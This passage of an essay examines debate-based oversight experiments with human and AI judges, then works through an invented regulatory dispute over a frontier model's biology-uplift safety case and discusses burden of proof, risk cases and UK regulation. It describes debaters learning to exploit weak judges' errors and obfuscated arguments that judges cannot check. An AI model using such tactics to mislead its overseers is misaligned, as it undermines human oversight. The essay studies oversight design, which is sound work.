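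One would expect this from Milgrom and Roberts's analysis. In the reading experiments, the debaters have opposed aims and both have the text, so whichever debater it supports can quote it. We can learn much less from the results about a dispute in which only one side has the text.

### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the newest experiment with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people online and asked them about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read or took part in a session with Claude Opus 4.5 on the question, and chose again. In a debate, two copies of the model each argued for one of the statements, in three turns of at most 100 words. About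 half of the participants in each condition started with a false general belief about the topic.

| Condition | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Majority vote of several people who read a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

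The improvements from the ordinary debate and from the two kinds of vote are statistically significant. The comparison with the single adviser is weaker than it looks. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, so part of its gain may be a return to the average. The two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, which could easily be chance with roughly a hundred people in each condition. The adviser also had to argue for the false statement in half the sessions, so a participant who always trusted it would have been right half the time.

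The votes are relevant to a panel of adjudicators. Carro and colleagues calculated them by grouping the answers of people in the debate and discussion conditions. When people discussed the question in groups after reading the debate, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. A panel might therefore benefit from having each member record a view before they confer.

Participants who were more confident after the debate were somewhat more likely to be right. Of those who were at least 75 percent confident, 74 percent were right, compared with 61 percent of everyone in the same sample. Raising the threshold to 85 percent confidence left little more than a quarter of the judgments, of which 75 percent were correct. A regulator who should approve a system only if it has at least a 0.9 probability of being safe could not rely on even the most confident of these judgments.

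### Language models as judges

Elasky and colleagues tested weaker language models as judges of stronger ones on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a program can check. In both the debate condition and the comparison condition, where it acts as an adviser, a stronger model argues for a solution it proposed itself rather than one chosen by the researchers. In the debate condition, the same model also acts as a critic, which may agree or disagree with the solution. The judge sees the problem and the solution, and decides whether the solution is correct.

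Each judge's score is its macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions. If 70 percent of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70 percent but a macro-F1 of about 41 percent. The last two columns below give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it checked the claims for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Checked, single adviser | Checked, debate |
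|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, mainly because the judges approved fewer wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions that they approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected about as many correct ones as before. In the other two pairings the effect was indistinguishable from zero. (With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points.)

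Judges benefited from debate when the critic was better at spotting wrong solutions than the judge was on its own and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. Judges that didn't benefit tended to summarise the critic's statements as if they were testimony. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking both conditions before relying on debate, but they present this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings.

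A successful judge scored within three points of the critic. The judge was in effect relying on the critic's ability, so a better critic would have helped it more than a longer debate. Removing all the rebuttals left 94 to 99 percent of the verdicts unchanged, whereas in the dispute over 500 euros almost every reply changed which party was ahead. On the programming problems, a second adviser who also argued for a solution did not produce the same benefit. The critic's disagreement was informative because the critic in this experiment could also agree with the solution, but if a defendant always disagrees, the judge can rely only on the reasons he gives.

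Carro and colleagues also had language models judge their science debates. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, which may be due to chance. The accuracy of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, which is almost certainly not due to chance. The debates made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly less accurate when the researchers instructed it to start from a false general belief, and slightly more accurate when they gave it a true one. The debates thus seem to have reinforced whatever view the judge already had.

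Several copies of one model do not amount to several independent adjudicators. The models were also tested on panels, and when all seven judges were copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. On panels of different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent.

Some evidence suggests that honest debaters have an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports such an advantage, but its questions were subjective, so nobody could measure whether the judges became more accurate. The advantage would also help a debater that sincerely holds a false belief.

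### From quiz questions to technical safety

How far these results carry over depends on what the parties are disputing. Some questions in a safety dispute closely resemble the experiments:

- *Does the test log contain the result that the applicant cites?* This is like the reading task, provided that both sides have the log. An opponent can quote the line that matters, and the adjudicator needs no expertise to read it.
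- *Does the calculation contain an error?* This is like the programming task. A critic can point to the faulty step or offer a counterexample, and the adjudicator gains if she can check it herself or have somebody check it for her.
- *Do the tests resemble the conditions in which people will use the system?* None of the experiments has a question like this. No text contains the answer, no program can verify it, and competent experts may honestly disagree.

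Theorists of debate also worry about "obfuscated arguments", which are persuasive but hard for the judge to evaluate. For example, an applicant might present a 400-step calculation that contains a mistake, and a critic might be fairly sure that the result is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. The critic's task is much easier in the programming experiment, where a single counterexample is enough to show that a solution is wrong.

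The correct answers in the experiments are also known, and in most of them the judge chooses between two answers only once. A regulator who refuses a system may never learn whether she was right, because nobody then uses it. She also deals with the same companies repeatedly, and they can learn from her decisions which arguments she accepts. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training models to debate before a weaker judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors. Riveret's litigants do much the same when they use a judge's past decisions to estimate what she will believe.

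Hearing both sides is therefore most useful to a weaker adjudicator when the opponent has access to the decisive evidence, knows more than she does, and can reduce the objection to something she can check. If the opponent lacks the evidence, the adjudicator can still learn from the better informed party's failure to produce it, as long as she knows it should exist and puts the burden of proof on that party. If neither set of conditions holds, the hearing may only make her more confident in her initial view, and she would do better to commission her own investigation.

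## An AI safety case argued before a regulator, worked through

This dispute is invented, but the studies both sides cite are real. A developer tells a regulator that its new language model gives novices no material help with dangerous biology work. A group of biosecurity researchers, the challenger, contests this. Both sides have read the same published studies, so neither can win by withholding a result. They disagree only about how much the studies prove.

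*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of safety case an "inability argument" because it relies on the system being too weak to cause serious harm. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took extra precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. The invented developer therefore makes a stronger claim than these three companies do.

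The regulator is the adjudicator. Under her rules, which are also invented, help is material if it makes a novice at least 1.25 times as likely to succeed. The side with the burden of persuasion must show that its claim has a probability of at least 0.9. This standard is the same for both sides so that the two versions of the dispute below differ only in who has the burden.

### The trial both sides rely on

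Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The tasks used low-risk materials and together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who assessed their results did not know which group each person was in.

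The researchers had decided in advance that their main measure would be whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). People with models were 0.79 times as likely to succeed, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with the models making success anywhere from much less likely to more than twice as likely.

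Because so few people succeeded, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how the trial had gone. For a typical task of this kind, they estimate that language models made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the models helped at all at 85.5 percent. (The two intervals have the same upper limit by coincidence.)

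### When the developer needs approval

In the first version of the dispute, the law forbids the developer to deploy its model until the regulator approves it. This matches a safety case, which, as Buhl and colleagues explain, assumes that a system is unsafe unless somebody argues convincingly that it is safe. The developer is therefore the plaintiff and has the burden of persuasion. The table leaves out the passes.

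| Move | Player | What the player does | Status at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | Claims that its model gives novices no material help | out |
| 2 | Challenger | Asks why (answers 1) | in |
| 3 | Developer | Argues that no more novices completed the core tasks with models than without them (answers 2) | out |
| 4 | Challenger | Undercuts 3: the trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect | in |
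| 5 | Challenger | Undercuts 3: the models in the trial were older than the developer's | in |
| 6 | Challenger | Rebuts 3: novices with models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task | out |
| 7 | Challenger | Rebuts 3: novices with models did far better in a study of computer-based biology tasks | out |
| 8 | Adjudicator | Rules 7 illegal, because the dispute is about laboratory work | in |
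| 9 | Developer | Undercuts 6: the interval includes no effect at all | in |
| 10 | Adjudicator | Ends the argumentation phase | |

The objection about size (4) is strong. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, concedes in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised its rate to 7.8 percent and put it ahead.

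The objection about age (5) depends on why the older models didn't help more. According to Hong and colleagues, models often gave participants wrong answers on the task that required the most analysis, and newer tools built for biology make fewer such errors. Companies launched four new frontier models during the trial, according to a member of the trial team writing for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do.

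The developer could make the same objection to the challenger's estimate of 1.42, since it comes from the same models. But this would do the developer little good, because newer models are usually more capable. The age of the models tested is therefore a better reason to doubt a finding that they don't help than a finding that they do.

The adjudicator adds nothing in the decision phase, so the objections in moves 4, 5 and 9 remain unanswered. Under Dung's procedure, they overrule both the developer's argument from the main result and the challenger's argument from the pooled estimate, so neither "no material help" nor "material help" is justified.

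Neither side's evidence would meet this standard even if the other side had said nothing, whereas in the gate dispute's tie, either side's evidence would have been enough by itself. The developer has the burden, so it loses and may not deploy the model.

### What else the developer could have said

The developer left moves 4 and 5 unanswered, though it had some possible replies. To argue that newer models would not have helped much more, it could have cited *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, in which Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed specialists and people with a strong forecasting record. After learning the result, the median respondent expected only 7 percent of people with models to complete the core tasks if somebody repeated the trial in 2026.

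The challenger would answer that the same survey is a poor guide. Before the respondents knew the result, their median forecast was 27 percent with models and 12 percent without, so they had greatly overestimated the effect and might have overcorrected afterwards. The adjudicator could reasonably treat the forecast as weak evidence that newer models are no more dangerous, not nearly enough to justify a probability of 0.9.

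The developer could also argue that the obstacle was practical skill, which a better model would not supply. This reply is more promising because it explains why the result might carry over to newer models. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this. However, two fifths of the people with models never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. People who learn to use the models better might get more practical help from them.

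The developer could also reply that Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests. If its public model has such classifiers, novices might get less help from it than from the models in the trial. This reply would change the safety case, because the developer would be arguing that its safeguards work rather than that its model is too weak to help. It would then need evidence about how easily people can get round the safeguards, which the trial doesn't provide.

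### When the law allows deployment by default

In the second version, the developer may deploy its model unless someone proves that the model gives novices material help. The challenger asks the regulator to stop the deployment, so she is the plaintiff and has the burden of proof. The arguments and rulings are the same as in the first version.

| Move | Player | What the player does | Status at the end |
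|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Challenger | Claims that the model gives novices material help | out |
| 2 | Developer | Asks why (answers 1) | in |
| 3 | Challenger | Argues that novices with models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (answers 2) | out |
| 4 | Challenger | Argues from the study of computer-based tasks (answers 2) | out |
| 5 | Adjudicator | Rules 4 illegal, because the dispute is about laboratory work | in |
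| 6 | Developer | Undercuts 3: the interval includes no effect at all | in |
| 7 | Developer | Rebuts 3: no more novices completed the core tasks with models than without them | out |
| 8 | Challenger | Undercuts 7: the trial had too few successes | in |
| 9 | Challenger | Undercuts 7: the models in the trial were older | in |
| 10 | Adjudicator | Ends the argumentation phase | |

The adjudicator again adds nothing. The challenger has undercut the developer's argument, but this doesn't help her, because she needed a good argument of her own. The developer's objection that the models may have had no effect defeats her estimate, so she loses and the developer may deploy the model.

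The same evidence therefore kept the model off the market under one law and let it onto the market under the other. The adjudicator made the same finding in both versions, that neither side had proved its claim, and the law determined the outcome.

The trial by Hong and colleagues did not change either outcome. Without it, the developer would have had no evidence when it needed approval, and the challenger would have had no admissible evidence when the law allowed deployment. Each would have lost as soon as the other side asked *why*. Even a large, careful experiment can therefore leave a regulator's decision at the legal default.

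The default also affects who pays for better evidence. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. A developer that needs approval has a reason to pay for another trial with its own model, but if the law allows deployment by default, it has little reason to run a trial that might count against it. The challenger would have to find the money and would probably need the developer's cooperation to test the model without its safeguards. The economic argument for putting the burden on the better informed party therefore favours requiring approval, at least where the developer could run a useful test at a reasonable cost.

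### Admitting the study of computer-based tasks

In both versions, the adjudicator excluded the challenger's second piece of evidence. It comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), in which novices attempted biology problems on a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The bottom of this interval is far above 1.25.

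Suppose the adjudicator admits the study because she decides that "dangerous biology work" includes planning experiments and working out why they failed. The developer can no longer object that the tasks were done on a computer. The challenger now has a strong argument, and nothing in the laboratory trial defeats it.

If the law allows deployment by default, this ruling alone reverses the outcome, and the challenger wins. If the developer needs approval, it still loses, but now because the adjudicator has positive evidence of help, whereas before the developer had merely failed to prove its claim. A larger laboratory trial might have saved the developer's case before the ruling but would not be enough after it.

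The ruling matters because of how the adjudicator defines the dispute. If she admitted the study but still counted only success in the laboratory, the developer could undercut it by pointing out that answering questions about experiments is different from carrying them out. The outcome would then be the same as if she had excluded the study. Hong and colleagues give the developer's argument some support, since models that do very well on biology tests made no clear difference to the main result of their trial.

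The developer could still question the quality of the study. Zhang and colleagues recruited only 10 people for the multiple-choice and written tasks and 47 others for the programming tasks, although each of the 10 worked for up to two months. The developer could also object that a correct answer matters less than the ability to act on it. But the adjudicator's wide definition of biology work already rules out that objection, before she weighs any evidence.

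### Lowering the standard of proof

Now suppose the study stays out, but the party with the burden has to show only that its claim is more likely than not. Hong and colleagues don't give the probability that the models made novices at least 1.25 times as likely to succeed. One can estimate it from the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 by assuming that the logarithm of the effect follows a bell curve. The answer is about 63 percent. (The same method gives 85 percent for any help at all, close to the published 85.5 percent.)

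At the original standard, the adjudicator could accept the developer's objection that the models may have had no effect, because a 14.5 percent chance of no benefit is more doubt than the standard allows. At the lower standard, the objection no longer holds, so she can undercut it in the decision phase and restore the challenger's estimate. The challenger then wins even when the law allows deployment by default, and a developer that needs approval still loses.

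The lower standard also weakens the challenger's objection that the trial had too few successes. The main result alone suggests that an increase of a quarter is unlikely, at about 23 percent by the same rough method. The developer's argument from that result now fails only because the models were older. If the adjudicator also rejected the objection about the models' age, she would have to choose between two analyses of the same trial that support opposite conclusions.

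She would need a priority argument to do this, and each side could offer one:

- The developer could say that the researchers fixed the main measure in advance and that somebody who fails one core task has not made a virus.
- The challenger could say that the main measure depends on nine successes, while the pooled estimate uses the results of all five tasks.

The pooled estimate seems the better guide to whether language models help with a typical task, because it uses much more information. It is less convincing for the whole sequence. Under the same statistical model, people with language models were an estimated 1.32 times as likely to complete the three core tasks, but the chance that the true figure is at least 1.25 is only about 52 percent.

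| | Developer needs approval | Law allows deployment by default |
|---|---|---|
| Original rulings | No deployment | Deployment |
| Study of computer-based tasks admitted as directly relevant | No deployment | No deployment |
| Claim needs to be only more likely than not | No deployment | No deployment |

Either change makes the burden irrelevant to the outcome, because the challenger can then prove her claim.

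### How much help is material

These results depend heavily on the figure of 1.25, and the regulator could have chosen another. The next table shows what the pooled estimate proves under different definitions. The estimate covers only the models in the trial, so a developer that needs approval would also have to show that the result holds for its newer model.

| Help is material if success is | Chance that the models helped that much | Proved at a standard of 0.9 | Proved if more likely than not is enough |
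|---|---|---|---|
| At all more likely | 85% | Neither claim | Material help |
| At least 1.25 times as likely | 63% | Neither claim | Material help |
| At least 1.5 times as likely | 41% | Neither claim | No material help |
| At least 2 times as likely | 13% | Neither claim | No material help |
| At least 5 times as likely | Under 1% | No material help | No material help |

At the lower standard, the winner changes when the definition moves from 1.25 to 1.5. A developer could therefore win by persuading the regulator to adopt the higher figure, without running any new tests. It is safer to fix the definition before anyone knows the results, for the same reason that researchers choose their main measure in advance.

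Parry and colleagues provide some help in choosing a figure. They asked their respondents to imagine that a repeat of the trial had success rates of 25 percent with models and 5 percent without. The median estimate of the risk that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028 then rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. (They defined this as an outbreak that causes at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage.)

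If these estimates are roughly right, a fivefold threshold would be far too high, since a regulator should worry about increases in such a risk much smaller than a doubling. But the estimates are opinions about a hypothetical experiment, given by people who had badly misjudged the real one. They also combine the effect of the models with whatever else such a result would suggest about AI in 2028. The regulator would still have to decide how much extra risk the public should accept, which no trial can determine.

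### Disagreements about evidence and about procedure

Writing out the moves separates questions that people easily run together when they argue about whether a model is dangerous.

| Disagreement | What it is about | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial have enough successes to rule out material help? | Evidence | A larger trial |
| Do results for mid-2025 models hold for a newer one? | Evidence | A trial with the newer model |
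| Do people who do better on computer-based tasks also do better in a laboratory? | Evidence | A trial that tests the same people on both |
| Does planning an experiment count as biology work? | Procedure | A ruling on the scope of the dispute |
| Who loses if neither side proves its claim? | Procedure | The law's default |
| How probable must a claim be? | Procedure | The standard of proof |
| How much help is material? | Policy | A decision about acceptable risk |

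If the developer and the challenger disagree about whether newer models would help more, they could agree on an experiment. More data will not narrow a disagreement about who should bear the burden, so they should take that question to whoever writes the law.

However, the choice of procedure limits which experiments are worth running. The success rate without models was 6.6 percent. With the method Hong and colleagues used to plan their trial, a new trial would need about 350 people in each group for a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, and about 4,300 in each group for the same chance of detecting an increase of a quarter. If a regulator defines material help as an increase of a quarter, requires strong proof and looks only at the whole sequence, nobody is likely to run the trial needed, and the party with the burden would lose almost automatically.

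She could avoid this by accepting evidence about individual steps, where more people succeed. Active Site reports that people with models did better at 16 of 17 steps, and that 69 percent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of those without. Such results are easier to obtain, but they are weaker evidence about whether a novice could complete the whole sequence.

### Why neither decision shows whether the model is safe

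When the adjudicator refuses approval, she finds that the developer has not proved its claim, which may still be true. When she allows deployment, she finds that the challenger has not proved hers. Someone who read only the second decision might easily mistake it for a certificate of safety, although the adjudicator had the same doubts about the model in both cases.

The claim in dispute is also much narrower than a claim of safety. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and the materials they needed, so the trial did not test whether a novice could obtain them. They warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. METR points out that the trial deals with only one threat, novices doing laboratory work. A model that is useless to novices could still help a trained biologist a great deal, and METR adds that studies of how models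 help teams of experts will be much harder to carry out.

A full safety case would have to connect the trial to an acceptable level of harm. In an illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer has to show that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. To estimate that chance from the trial, the developer would need to know how many people would try to make a dangerous virus, how many could get the materials, how often they would succeed without a model, and how many deaths would follow. The adversaries in the invented dispute never mention any of these numbers, and the rules of the dialogue do not require them to.

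## Where a regulator's task differs from a judge's

The adjudicator in these models decides only the dispute that the adversaries bring her, so the adversaries in the invented biology dispute could ignore most of what matters to public safety. That is usually fine in a lawsuit. The two neighbours in the gate case, for example, will bear the result themselves, so they can choose what to argue about and when to stop. But most of the people an unsafe AI system would harm take no part in the dispute over its safety case, and several rules that work well in court serve them badly.

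### When the challenger gives up

Once a defendant concedes the main claim, Prakken's adjudicator has to end the argumentation phase with the plaintiff permanently ahead. In the dispute over 500 euros, a defendant who conceded would be giving away only her own money, but a challenger who concedes that an AI system is safe enough gives up a protection that belongs to other people. She may concede because she has run out of money, because the developer has offered to fund her research, or because she is mistaken about the system's safety.

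It is better to change what a concession does than to have the regulator strike it out as illegal, since it would be odd to treat an honest change of mind as a breach of procedure. The changed rule is that a concession alone no longer puts the main claim in. Suppose a challenger asks why a system is safe and then concedes before the developer has answered. Prakken's rule would put the claim in immediately, but under the changed rule the unanswered question keeps it out, so the developer still has to give its argument.

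That doesn't help if the challenger concedes at once, because the developer then has no question to answer. The regulator must therefore also be able to ask *why*, which the 2008 rules forbid her to do during the argumentation phase. With both changes, the public loses an advocate when the challenger gives up, but the developer still has to prove its case.

Agreement on smaller points is still useful. If both sides accept that a test had 500 runs, proving it would waste time. The regulator could accept agreed points by default and question those that the challenger has no way of knowing.

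A regulator needs less control over a developer's concessions than a judge needs over a litigant's. If a developer seeking approval admits that its system is unsafe, the regulator can refuse approval and close the case. But if people already use the system, the developer should not be able to end the dispute by withdrawing its safety case, since the danger would remain.

### A regulator can investigate

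Unlike a Dutch civil judge, a regulator should not accept a claim she knows to be false just because both parties agree on it. She can often find out more by testing the system or paying somebody else to test it.

Prakken's adjudicator can add her own arguments only in the decision phase, when the adversaries can no longer reply. If a regulator introduced a new test at that point, nobody could tell her that the laboratory had used the wrong version of the model. She should introduce her evidence in the argumentation phase, where both sides can attack it, and reopen that phase for anything she finds later.

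The threshold formula from decision theory can be extended to show when a test is worth having. As before, p is the probability of safety, B the benefit and L the loss.

1. With a perfect test, the regulator approves the system only if it is safe, so the expected value is pB.
2. Without a test, she can refuse, which is worth 0, or approve, which is worth pB − (1 − p)L. She chooses whichever is better.
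3. The test is therefore worth pB if she would otherwise refuse, and (1 − p)L if she would otherwise approve.

The next table assumes a benefit of 1 and a loss of 9, which puts the threshold for approval at 0.9.

| Probability that the system is safe | Best decision without a test | Value without a test | Value with a perfect test | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Refuse | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
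| 0.8 | Refuse | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | Either | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | Approve | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | Approve | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

A test is most valuable when the probability is at the threshold. In such a close case, a judge has to decide on the evidence she has, while a regulator can postpone the decision and look for more. Real tests are sometimes wrong, cost money and take time, so they are worth less than the figures in the last column.

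A regulator who has ordered a test may also give its results too much weight. The NRC reduces this problem by having its staff investigate and a separate board decide. Developers may do less testing if they expect the regulator to fill the gaps. She can discourage this by charging them for her tests and leaving the burden of persuasion unchanged.

### Approvals with conditions

A judge decides whether or not the defendant owes the 500 euros, but a regulator has more than two options. She could let only vetted laboratories use a model, limit what it may do, or approve it for six months.

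A dialogue game can represent each option as a separate claim. The claim that a model is safe enough for vetted laboratories may succeed even if the claim that it is safe enough for anyone to use fails. Suppose the regulator gives the model a 0.8 probability of being safe. With a benefit of 1 and a loss of 9, a general release has an expected value of −1, so she should refuse it. Restricting the model to vetted laboratories might reduce the benefit to 0.5 and the loss to 1. The probability of safety needed to justify approval then falls from 0.9 to about 0.67, and approval has an expected value of 0.2.

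These figures assume that the vetting works. A regulator who adds a condition at the last minute, to avoid choosing between approval and refusal, relies on a premise that neither side has examined. She should propose her conditions while the adversaries are still arguing, so that the challenger can explain how people would evade them and the developer can say what they would cost.

The approval may also need to change later, because the developer may update its model or users may find new ways to misuse it, whereas later events don't change whether a van hit a gate in March. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system goes out of service. They criticise most work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly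 because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that test flights are only part of the evidence.

Conditions could work like the assumptions in Carneades, which stand until somebody questions them. If monitoring suggested that unvetted people were using the model, the developer would have to show that the restriction still worked, or the approval would lapse.

A regulator should require a stronger case before she approves a step that nobody can reverse, because the loss from a wrong approval is larger when she cannot correct it. For example, once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that people need to run it, anyone can copy them, and the regulator can no longer enforce a limit on who uses the model.

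British safety regulation also uses a test that would seem strange in a dispute about a debt. Under the ALARP principle, a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that whoever is responsible for a risk may stop reducing it when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A challenger could therefore win by naming a cheap safeguard that the developer had left out, even without showing that the system was unsafe. The developer would have to answer that the safeguard would not work or would cost far too much.

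Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP also helps with extreme risks, where even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe would seem to make the severity infinite. But ALARP seems unable to do this alone, because the regulator still needs a finite estimate of the harm. If the harm is infinite, no cost is disproportionate, and a developer could never stop adding safeguards.

### Evidence that the challenger may not see

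A party to an ordinary lawsuit can usually read the evidence against it. In a safety dispute, the developer may have good reasons for keeping some evidence from the challenger. For example, a report on how testers got a model to explain a dangerous experiment would help anyone who wanted to carry out that experiment. Other secrets mainly protect the developer from competitors.

Secrecy makes an argument look stronger than it is. Suppose the developer says that its safeguards work because an internal team attacked them 10,000 times and got through twice. The challenger can ask why anyone should believe this, but she can't object that the team attacked only in English, because she doesn't know that it did. Once the developer has backed up its figures, its argument is accepted, just as if it had survived informed criticism.

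The regulator could treat any premise that only one side can examine as disputed from the start. The developer would then have to convince her of it even if the challenger raised no objection. But she may not have the time or expertise to find any faults in it herself, so it would be better for someone with access to the evidence to argue the challenger's side.

British courts do something similar in some national security cases. A lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and contests it on behalf of the party who cannot see it. After seeing it, the advocate generally may not discuss the case with that party. In a safety dispute, this rule could stop the advocate from learning that the challenger's experts had already found a weakness in the same safeguard. The challenger should therefore hand over her questions and results before the advocate sees anything confidential.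 The advocate would also need engineers who could run their own tests.

The developer could still publish a lot, such as the number and kinds of attacks it tried, while withholding the prompts that worked. If it refused to show the full results even to a security-cleared expert, the regulator could disregard them. This would give the developer a reason to cooperate, because it needs the evidence to win.

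### Who makes the case against the system

Sometimes no challenger comes forward, because a challenge takes money and expertise, and the people at risk may never have heard of the system. To remedy this, Clymer and colleagues suggested in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) that a regulator should review a "risk case", which argues that the system is too dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. They compared this to putting AI on trial. The International AI Safety Report later cited the recommendation.

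A risk case can also cover dangers that the safety case leaves out. The developer in the biology dispute chose to make a claim about novices, and a challenger who could only attack that claim would never get a ruling on whether the model helped trained biologists. A risk case could start with that question. To reach a single decision, the regulator should treat the arguments in the risk case as attacks on the claim that the system is safe enough. Otherwise she may end up with two convincing documents, neither of which rebuts the other.

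Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them. They add that Clymer and colleagues discussed risk cases only briefly.

In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, the Nimrod Review of 2009, found serious errors in the aircraft's safety case. The people who prepared it had tended to assume that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand. He wanted their writers to look for dangers instead of collecting support for a conclusion they already believed.

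Haddon-Cave's risk case was therefore an improved version of the same document, and the people responsible for the aircraft would still have been responsible for it. Clymer and colleagues propose a second document that argues the opposite side. A ministry could reject Haddon-Cave's idea for reasons unrelated to hearing from an opponent, and Feakins and colleagues do not report its reasons. The objection shows that the name is confusing, but a regulator might still learn something from a written case against a system.

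A developer that expects someone else to write the risk case may put less effort into finding hazards. In safety engineering, developers identify hazards early so that they can change the design, and an outsider who arrives shortly before release is too late for that, so the regulator should still require a full hazard analysis from the developer.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a related proposal in 2025, arguing that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that companies should publish risk reports instead. His proposal is closer to Haddon-Cave's idea than Clymer and colleagues' proposal is, because the company would write the report about its own system.

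If nobody volunteers to write a risk case, the regulator has to pay for one. A team paid only to object will always find objections, so she will learn little from the fact that it objects. The team should therefore say how serious it thinks each danger is and be free to agree with the developer, as the critic was in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. The regulator should also check for conflicts of interest, since a consultancy that hopes to work for the developer later might go easy on it.

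### A review tool without an adjudicator

Engineers often find faults in a safety case by questioning its writers. In *Computer-Assisted Safety Argument Review* (2015), Tangming Yuan, Tim Kelly and Tianhua Xu turned this kind of review into a structured dialogue supported by software. One side puts forward the elements of a safety argument, and the other scrutinises them.

Such a dialogue could expose missing arguments in a safety case. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case template that offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument linking the two. A reviewer who asked why the evidence supported the claim would find no answer in the template.

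The dialogue has no adjudicator. A developer and a reviewer who both want to improve the argument don't need one when they agree that something is a fault, because the developer can correct it. If they disagree, somebody else has to decide. A regulator could therefore use such a tool as Gordon intended his Pleadings Game, to settle misunderstandings and identify the issues that need a hearing. One could test the tool's value by planting faults in several safety cases and comparing how many of those faults reviewers find with and without it.

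### How review works in late 2026

The United Kingdom has a strong investigator of frontier AI safety, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), but no adjudicator. *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (18 November 2026), notes that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. AISI tests models with the voluntary cooperation of their developers. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company safety assessments differ.

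AISI has not claimed the power to settle such a disagreement. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reports that the institute told an earlier committee it would not designate any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. Another regulator could not settle the disagreement either. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to prevent a release.

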